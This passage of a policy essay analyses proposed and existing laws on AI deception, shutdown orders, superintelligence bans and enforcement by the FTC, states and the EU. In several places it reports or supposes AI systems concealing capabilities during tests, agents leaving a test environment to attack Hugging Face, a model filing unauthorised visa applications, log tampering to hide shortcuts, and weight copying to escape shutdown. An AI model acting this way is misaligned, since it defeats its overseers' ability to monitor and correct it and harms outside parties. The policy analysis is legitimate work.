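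From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so any detail about an incident may identify the company, and to protect anonymity the office may publish little more than the number of incidents. Warning other developers about a flaw as soon as the affected company has fixed it would be more useful, and would not require naming that company.

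## Shutdown orders, pauses and bans

SB 53 gives California no power to shut down a model, even after officials learn from a report that the model has deceived its developer. Two bills in the US Congress go further. One would let the government order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents, including concealment. The other would pause the development of advanced AI and ban any system that shows one of several dangerous abilities, including deceiving people.

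### A power to switch models off

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. It would cover companies that run an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

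The government would value the computing power at current cloud prices. At about $2 per chip per hour, the $100 million threshold is close to the one in S. 2938, the federal testing bill. If prices halved, $100 million would buy twice as much computing, and the law would no longer cover some models. The department could correct for this when it makes its required yearly update to the definitions. The law may not cover a company that only publishes its model's weights. Even if it did, a shutdown order could not reach copies on other people's computers.

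Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
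- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions without permission.

### Why concealment is enough

The bill does not explain why concealment should count when nobody has been hurt. The reason is probably that officials can switch off a model only if they know something is wrong, so a model that hides from its monitors can prevent its own shutdown.

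The clause is much broader than the one in SB 53, which also requires deceptive techniques and a materially increased catastrophic risk. Read literally, Lieu's bill would cover a coding agent that deletes one line of a log to hide a shortcut from a monitor. It would be reasonable to open an inquiry over such an incident, but not to shut down a product that millions of people use.

The exception for testing, however, may be too broad. SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas Lieu's bill exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing" of every kind. Models have the most reason to hide a capability during a test, as OpenAI's o3 did in the chemistry test, so the clause would miss many hidden capabilities. OpenAI could also have argued that its agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment,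 which those agents had left, but it sets no such condition for other tests. The draft is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the attack, so Lieu could not have had that case in mind.

### Orders and appeals

The Secretary would first have to determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could require any of the four actions that companies must be able to carry out. The risk of an incident would not justify an order, but under the bill the department would have to consider requiring companies to have graduated plans for credible risks, with steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version.

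A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practical, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights would let investigators study the model and let the company restart it if the order turned out to be a mistake.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company could therefore lose a week of business and never hear why its request failed. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

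Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense in an emergency, but it makes mistakes expensive. Let *p* be the probability that the concealment is real, *H* the harm that the order would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the order to the company and its users. The order is worth its cost if:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *H* > *C* / *p*

In the earlier example of a good test for concealment, about 30% of flagged models were concealing something. If shutting down a flagged model for a week costs $50 million, the order is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than about $167 million of harm when the model is concealing something. Slowing the model down might cost only $5 million, which would lower that threshold to about $17 million. This favours trying mild measures first, unless the harm would be irreversible.

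A shutdown would probably have worked against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they relied on models running on OpenAI's systems to make decisions and adapt the attack. It would not work against a model that had already copied its weights to a computer nobody knew about.

### Pausing advanced AI

A pause is more severe than a shutdown order because it also applies to companies whose models have shown no problems. In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed an indirect pause. His bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI, but companies could still train deceptive models in existing ones.

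In September, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, and a cluster of 100,000 chips could reach it in about three days. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

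Those conditions could take years to meet. Building a cabinet department is slow, and a president who wanted the pause to last could leave its posts empty.

### Banning superintelligence and its precursors

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which Stan reports it defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording might have covered a model already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the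 model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence.

The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call reports that they include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. In a critical article in Reason, Del Schlangen also lists the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any of the six, including systems that a company uses only internally.

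People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Anyone who trains language models knows they can lie, so requiring awareness of the risk would protect few engineers.

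### Capability or conduct

A government can ban deceptive conduct, or it can ban any system able to deceive. The EU's ban on manipulative techniques and the concealment clause in Lieu's bill apply to conduct, while Sanders and Casar would outlaw the capacity to deceive humans.

In experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories that GPT-4o had argued for, though it could presumably have argued for them just as well. A ban on conduct would reward the developer for this improvement, while a ban on capability would make both models illegal.

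The argument for banning capabilities is that a ban on conduct may take effect too late. The LessWrong post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes this point about bans that define forbidden AI by whether it could lead to human extinction. It recommends banning concrete precursors with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties do, and warns that companies would find ways around a vague rule. By that standard, "the capacity to deceive humans" is a precursor without a clear threshold, because deceptiveness, unlike uranium enrichment, has no agreed measure.

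Park, who led the 2023 survey of AI deception, recommends classifying deceptive systems as high-risk if a ban is "politically infeasible at the current moment", according to Neuroscience News' *The Rise of Deceptive AI*. Developers would then have to test their systems and keep records instead of facing prison.

### Five hard cases

A novelist may ask a chatbot to write a swindler's sales pitch. A convincing pitch improves the chapter, and no reader mistakes it for a real offer. The same pitch emailed to a pensioner would be fraud. Both uses rely on the same ability, so a rule about capability cannot distinguish them the way a rule about conduct can.

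In some games, deception is part of playing well. Suppose a poker pot holds $100 and a program bets another $100. Its opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if one in three of these bets is a bluff. If the program never bluffed, a sensible opponent would fold whenever it bet, and it would win very little with its good hands. A ban on the capacity to bluff would therefore ban good poker programs. Park responds that cheating at games can lead to "breakthroughs in deceptive AI capabilities" elsewhere. That is plausible for CICERO, which lied in ordinary English, but much less so for a program that can only bet.

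Negotiation is harder, because the other side can lose money. Neuroscience News mentions AI systems that misrepresented their preferences to gain an advantage. People do this too, and American rules of legal ethics generally don't treat a lawyer's claim about the lowest settlement a client will accept as a statement of material fact. But claiming that a crashed car has never been in an accident is fraud. Lawmakers could apply the same distinction to AI agents, or they could be stricter and let an agent withhold its limit but not lie about it.

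Another case is a bank that wants to train a filter to recognise scam messages. It may have too few real ones, so it has a language model write thousands more. These messages go only to the filter, so they deceive nobody, but the model that writes them clearly has the forbidden capacity.

Safety researchers go further and train models to deceive on purpose, a practice that Starace and colleagues examine. To check whether a test catches 80% of concealing models, researchers need models they know are concealing something. A ban on developing or possessing such models would make it much harder to tell whether any test for deception works. A capability ban would therefore need a research exemption like the one in the EU's ban. The exemption should include containment conditions, because the Hugging Face attack also began in a test.

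### Whether deception can be separated from competence

Critics of a capability ban can argue that the ability to deceive comes with general competence. To deceive someone, a model has to infer what they believe, produce a falsehood that fits, and keep its later statements consistent. A tutor needs the first skill to see where a pupil went wrong, and a novelist needs all three. If no developer can remove the ability to deceive without ruining the model, banning that ability means banning capable general-purpose models.

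Sanders and Casar say that their proposed agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the examples they give are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, not deception. Removing the ability to deceive looks harder. The anti-scheming training that OpenAI and Apollo Research tested made o3 act covertly far less often, but nothing suggests that it removed the model's ability to mislead people.

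The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that could cost Americans medical breakthroughs and lower prices. Casar addressed such concerns at the bill's launch, saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the technology's medical potential. He is right about some systems. The ban might not cover a program that predicts protein shapes, since it does not talk to anyone, but it would probably cover a general-purpose model that helps a doctor with a diagnosis.

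Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by basing the ban on a narrower capability, such as the ability to get past a company's own monitor. Testers could tell a model to carry out a forbidden task secretly 1,000 times, and the law could bar the company from using the model if the monitor missed more than ten attempts. This threshold would be clear, and the company could meet it by building a better monitor instead of a less capable model. It would not protect users from lies, and a model might get caught on purpose if it recognised the test.

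### Proving concealment

A ban on conduct avoids the problem of competence, but violations are hard to prove. Anyone can show that a chatbot can lie by asking it to, but showing that a model hid something from its monitors is much harder. Showing that it hid an intention, as described in Lieu's bill, requires first deciding what the model intended. An agent that leaves a failed step out of its summary may be concealing the failure or just summarising badly. Park himself doubts whether governments can strictly enforce rules on deception while developers lack the techniques to control their systems.

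This objection is stronger against prison sentences than against emergency orders. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but an official who finds altered logs can slow a model down for a few days while engineers investigate. But Lieu's bill does not specify how sure the Secretary must be. A sensible rule would require stronger evidence for a complete shutdown than for a brief restriction.

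### Models already in use

Schlangen argues in Reason that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw existing models by its sponsors' own account. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. The argument is even stronger for deception, since GPT-4o's success at promoting conspiracy theories shows that a model from 2024 could already deceive.

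Supporters of a ban answer complaints about definitions by arguing that laws often regulate categories that need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late. *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition on the campaigning site Resistbot, attributes this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The argument is a fair defence of an imprecise definition of superintelligence. It does not help with definitions based on the capacity to deceive, which are too broad, since experts would agree that nearly all models have that capacity. Vagueness is also more dangerous in criminal law, where American courts can strike down a statute that does not make clear what it forbids.

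Some supporters may welcome a ban on current models. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", but his statement concerns future systems. Other people who worry about superintelligence want something milder. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

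Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. He told a podcast in November that this "skinny bill" would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The bill would presumably not cover deception.

### Development abroad

The last premise is that other countries will continue if the United States stops. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If they do continue, a ban might leave Americans facing equally deceptive models from abroad, with less expertise to detect the deception.

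Sanders replies that the two countries will have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades, but acknowledges that governments will not adopt it soon. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence, written by the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

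Export controls and a treaty may also work against each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed restricting China's access to chips while negotiating a deal that would limit recursive self-improvement and allow a joint pause. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that the longer China expects the restrictions to last, the less reason it has to sign, and proposes lifting them as part of the deal.

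A treaty limiting computing power would be easier to verify than one limiting deception. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors checking whether a foreign model deceived its developers would need access to the model and would have to rely on today's unreliable tests. The 10^25 threshold for the pause is therefore easier to turn into a treaty than the list of precursors.

Competition from abroad is a much weaker objection to Lieu's bill. A model that deceives its operators first endangers the company and country that run it, whatever anyone else is building. The ability to switch it off also does little to slow development of the next model.

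## Who enforces the rules and whether the penalties deter

Lieu's bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, but a company pays a fine only after someone has noticed, investigated and proved a violation. In the United States, the FTC and the state attorneys general share most of that work. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities are responsible for it.

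| Stage | US federal government | US states | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Consumers complain to the FTC; companies report incidents | Consumers and whistleblowers complain; companies report to California's emergency office | Users and rival companies complain; companies report incidents to the AI Office |
| Investigation | The FTC demands documents and testimony | Attorneys general issue subpoenas | The AI Office demands documents and can test models itself |
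| Proof | The FTC proves its case to its own judge or a federal court, or settles | The attorney general sues in court, or settles | The Commission hears the company and decides; the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice |
| Penalty | Usually an order for a first offence, and fines for breaking it | Fines, repayments and court orders | Fines based on worldwide turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

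### How officials learn of a violation

Some violations are easy to see. For example, anyone can open a companion app and check whether it discloses that it is AI. Violations inside a company's systems are much harder to find, and officials usually depend on the company to report them.

In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the department's website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the department had processed none of them. Anthropic made the disclosure about five months after the first application.

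The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, declared that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents, but it named no penalty for companies that don't. Its leaders then warned that they would not accept "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

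A duty based on a press statement is hard to enforce in court. Companies may comply anyway, because FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is one of the task force's leaders. His role also gives them a reason not to report incidents, since a report could become evidence against them. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

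### The FTC's cases

The FTC can act against a misleading claim without proving the company meant to deceive anyone. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under its general ban on deception. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and a company that breaks the order can owe about $53,000 per violation. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main method of recovering customers' money in court.

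A company can therefore pay little for a first deception and far more for a second. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year.

The FTC's AI cases have mostly involved small companies and first offences. The agency said DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The company paid $193,000 and had to warn past subscribers. Workado claimed its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was only 53% accurate in tests on general writing, and in 2025 it ordered the company to stop making claims it could not support.

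Rytr's writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews that had little to do with what the user had typed in, and in December 2024 the FTC barred the company from selling such a service. A year later, under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

In these cases the FTC kept its orders against companies that misdescribed their own AI but dropped the one against a company whose tool could help other people deceive. This distinction is reasonable, since a tool that writes reviews also has honest uses. But someone cheated by fake reviews then has to seek redress from the person who posted them, who may be impossible to find.

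### Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic

Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency turned to the largest developers in October 2026, sending OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may treat this unusual subject as an ordinary deception case, comparing what the companies promised with what their models did.

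OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twelve days after the first demands, the FTC ordered Anthropic executives to testify. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

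The demand for testimony arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. The company had already warned them that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. Such costs and changes can deter a company before the FTC proves anything, but they can also punish one that has done nothing wrong. That is a serious concern when the FTC's head also helps lead a presidential task force.

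### State attorneys general

States can often seek fines for a first offence. On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, eight states sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia while pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

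The eight states suing OpenAI are a small group for such a lawsuit. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and that seven of the eight now suing OpenAI are Republicans. Florida had sued the company in June, and California followed in November over the break-in at Hugging Face.

States can win large settlements by acting together. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures, ending a trial over social media addiction and settling nearly every state's claims. The payment equals roughly a month of Meta's revenue, and the settlement came almost three years after the states first sued. An AI company may replace its main model several times in that period.

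The states suing OpenAI will need more evidence than some terrible conversations, because OpenAI can answer that any system used by hundreds of millions of people will sometimes fail. The states' case is stronger if they can show that the company knew how often such conversations happened and still told the public that ChatGPT was safe.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, question a developer and test a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a violation, the Commission can require changes, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that refuses access for testing risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules for general-purpose models, so it gains little by hiding evidence.

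National authorities enforce most of the other rules, including the duty to label deepfakes. The AI Office can supervise a chatbot as well as the model behind it if one company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's enforcement of an older European law, the Digital Services Act, gives some idea of how quickly it might work. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly because the site's blue tick misled users about which accounts X had verified. An AI case could easily take longer, because anyone could see the tick, whereas the evidence that a model deceived its developer is on the developer's own computers.

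### Fines measured in minutes

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, as WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, explains. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute, so it would earn back the maximum fine in ten and a half minutes. For such a company the main penalties compare as follows:

| Law or bill | Penalty | Equivalent for a company earning $50 billion a year |
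|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Up to $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes of revenue |
| S. 2938, bill | At least $1 million a day | At the minimum, 0.7% of each day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Up to $2 million a day | 1.5% of each day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act, for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | 15% of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models and disclosure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue |
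| EU AI Act, banned manipulation | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if that is more | $3.5 billion, or 26 days of revenue |

Whether a fine deters depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose that a new model will raise this company's revenue by 5%, and that a proper risk assessment would delay its release by a week. The delay would cost the company about $48 million in revenue. Skipping the assessment would cost it at most $1 million, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, even if the state were certain to find out. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI broke the law three times, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for those violations, about half an hour of total revenue for a company of this size.

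The European maximum fine of $1.5 billion outweighs a $48 million gain if the chance of paying it is above 3.2%, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. The largest fine so far under the EU's data protection law, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was about 1% of Meta's turnover, although the law allows 4%. At 1% of turnover, the fine here would be $500 million, and the chance of paying it would have to be almost 10% to outweigh the gain. A chance that high is still plausible for a company that the AI Office watches closely.

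S. 2938 sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day and no maximum, so a court could impose far more. But at the minimum, a company with revenue of $137 million a day could deploy an untested model for a year and pay $365 million, or 0.7% of its revenue. The Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day is a stronger deterrent, but the company might still pay it for a few days to keep its main product running, because shutting that product down could cost it most of its daily revenue.

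A flat fine takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. SB 53's fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company just above that line, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. The companies with the most capable models have higher revenue, so the fine deters them least.

California's older consumer law may expose AI companies to larger penalties than SB 53 does. It allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading message separately, so 400 messages could bring the same $1 million maximum as one violation of SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state's suit against OpenAI relies partly on this law. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its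 safety controls, and counted one violation per person, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

SB 53 would deter more if its fines rose with revenue, as the EU's do, or if each day of a continuing violation counted separately. But raising the maximum would make the law's vague terms more dangerous for companies. A company that faced a $1.5 billion fine for misjudging whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" would have good reason to demand a clearer definition first.

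### Private lawsuits

Private groups can sue where officials have not. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

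The suit's use of California's unfair competition law helps explain both its ambition and its weakness. The law lets a private claimant seek an injunction, which can protect the public as well as the claimant. But since 2004 the claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. An advocacy group can sometimes qualify by showing that it diverted staff and money to respond to the practice, as the state's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). That case concerned an insurer's policy on referrals, and an order halting an industry's research would go much further.

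The companies cannot easily dismiss the danger as fantasy, because their own executives have warned of it. But a warning about future models does not prove that today's development is unfair, and judges may well leave it to Congress to decide whether to stop that development. Even an unsuccessful suit could force the companies to hand over internal documents if it got far enough. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, so a lawsuit may be one of the few ways outsiders can see such evidence.

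California's SB 243 lets people sue if they are harmed by a companion chatbot that fails to disclose that it is AI. They can recover $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. SB 53 has no equivalent, and only the attorney general can seek its fines. This protects developers from many weak claims, but it makes enforcement depend heavily on one office's budget and priorities.

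### Evidence that only the company holds

The FTC has little more than a thousand employees to police mergers, scams and privacy across the economy. The EU's AI Office had about 125 in 2025, including people who fund research and promote the use of AI. Neither could easily read through a large developer's records. Anthropic, for example, had to search about 481 million transcripts with its own tools when it looked for break-ins by its models.

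An investigator can ask for a sample of such records, but the company knows which ones exist and how to search them. Testing the model directly, as the AI Office can, shows how it behaves now but not what an earlier version did. The company may also have kept no records. A court could presume a violation if a developer failed to keep the logs that would settle the question, much as the EU's product liability rules presume a defect when a company refuses to disclose evidence. Developers would then have to store more of their users' conversations, so the rule should cover developers' own agents and test systems before it covers the public's chats.

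The US government's testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A tester's findings are weaker evidence if people suspect that the company was chosen for political reasons.

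### Open models and foreign developers

A fine can penalize a company only if the regulator can collect it. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, and most developers based elsewhere must appoint a representative there. An American state has less power over a Chinese company that has no office or customers in the state.

Blocking a product is sometimes easier than collecting a fine. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so anyone in Italy could still download and run them. Enforcement for open models therefore works best against businesses that build products on them, because those businesses have customers and assets.

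Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, would make foreign AI developers register an agent in the United States, so that courts have someone to deal with. It would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The bill would treat a breach like a violation of an FTC rule, so the FTC could seek fines for a first offence. State attorneys general could sue too, but not while the FTC had a case pending against the same company for the same violation. This limit would spare companies duplicate lawsuits, but states would have to wait for even a slow or weak federal case to end.

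### Whether federal policy can displace state law

Much of the American enforcement described here depends on state law, which the federal government is trying to restrict. Congress can pre-empt state AI laws, meaning override them with a federal statute, but it has not done so, and the administration has tried other means.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The order also prompted the FTC's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy.

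The order's theory is that some state laws force companies to deceive people. Suppose a state requires a company to adjust a hiring model so that it doesn't disadvantage one group of applicants. If the model's original ranking was accurate, the adjustment makes it less accurate. Customers expect accurate results, so a company that doesn't tell them about the change has deceived them. Under this theory, the state law requires deception that federal law prohibits, so federal law prevails. The FTC adopted much of this reasoning in its proposal, as Law360 reports in *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

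The first step is doubtful, because a ranking that reproduces past discrimination may not be accurate. The proposal's exception for disclosure is a bigger problem for the theory. If a company can avoid deceiving anyone by telling customers about the adjustment, it can obey both laws, so the laws don't conflict. Techdirt also objected that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer.

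The FTC's authority to override state law is also weak. According to Broadband Breakfast, the agency asserts in its proposal that federal rules implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar claim by the Food and Drug Administration that its drug-labelling rules displaced state lawsuits.

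Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC singled out, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The state faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, and in May, before any court had ruled, it replaced the law with a version based on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Federal pressure can apparently weaken state laws even if the legal theory behind it would fail in court.

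The theory is most dangerous to state laws that govern the content of a model's answers. A truthfulness standard could be at risk if the state and the FTC disagreed about what was true. The theory has little bearing on a duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI or to report an incident.

### Bills to pre-empt state law

A federal statute could pre-empt those duties too. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In exchange, the bill offered federal rules stricter than SB 53 in some respects.

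Under Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, licensed auditors would check whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This goes further than SB 53, which requires no audit and sets no minimum standard. But a developer could meet the Act's standard by predicting enormous benefits, which are as hard to measure as the risk.

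The draft also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include any loss of control and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even without injury or deception. The attack on Hugging Face would have counted on both grounds. Every successful attempt by a user to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules might also count, which could give the government more reports than it can handle. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

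The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has the same two sponsors, and Broadband Breakfast describes it as the leading bill. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are close to the core of SB 53. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate companies that deploy AI, so most companion chatbot laws and the consumer protection suits against OpenAI would probably survive.

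In November, with Democrats due to take control of the House in January, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead. State laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force, and the federal act would override weaker ones. This would be much better for enforcement, since state investigators could keep enforcing the stronger laws. But somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's, for example, but only California's law protects whistleblowers. A court could strike down one law entirely if it compared them as a whole, or keep the stricter parts of each if it compared them clause by clause.

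## Arguments for regulating before the harms are established

Whoever ends up writing the rules, Congress or the states, has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Researchers have counted losses from AI-assisted fraud and measured changes in belief, but the worst harms, such as a model that deceives its overseers until they lose control of it, are still projections. People who want governments to act now can put their case as an argument with four premises:

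1. Some harms of AI deception could be irreversible, or could come to light too late to prevent.
2. AI companies hold most of the evidence about these harms and will not produce enough of it unless the law requires them to.
3. The better a system deceives, the harder it is to catch, so waiting may not make the evidence clearer.
4. Rules are easier to set before an industry and its habits are fixed.

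If all four premises are true, a government that waits for proof of harm may get it only after the damage is done, or never. But some of the premises have much stronger evidence than others, and they do not all support the same kind of rule.

### Harms that cannot be undone

One argument for regulating early is that some harms from AI deception can't be undone. An airline can refund a customer whom its chatbot misled, but nobody can recall a model that has deceived its operators and copied its weights to computers they don't know about. Other harms, such as the damage to science and public debate from millions of slightly wrong answers, are reversible at first but build up unnoticed.

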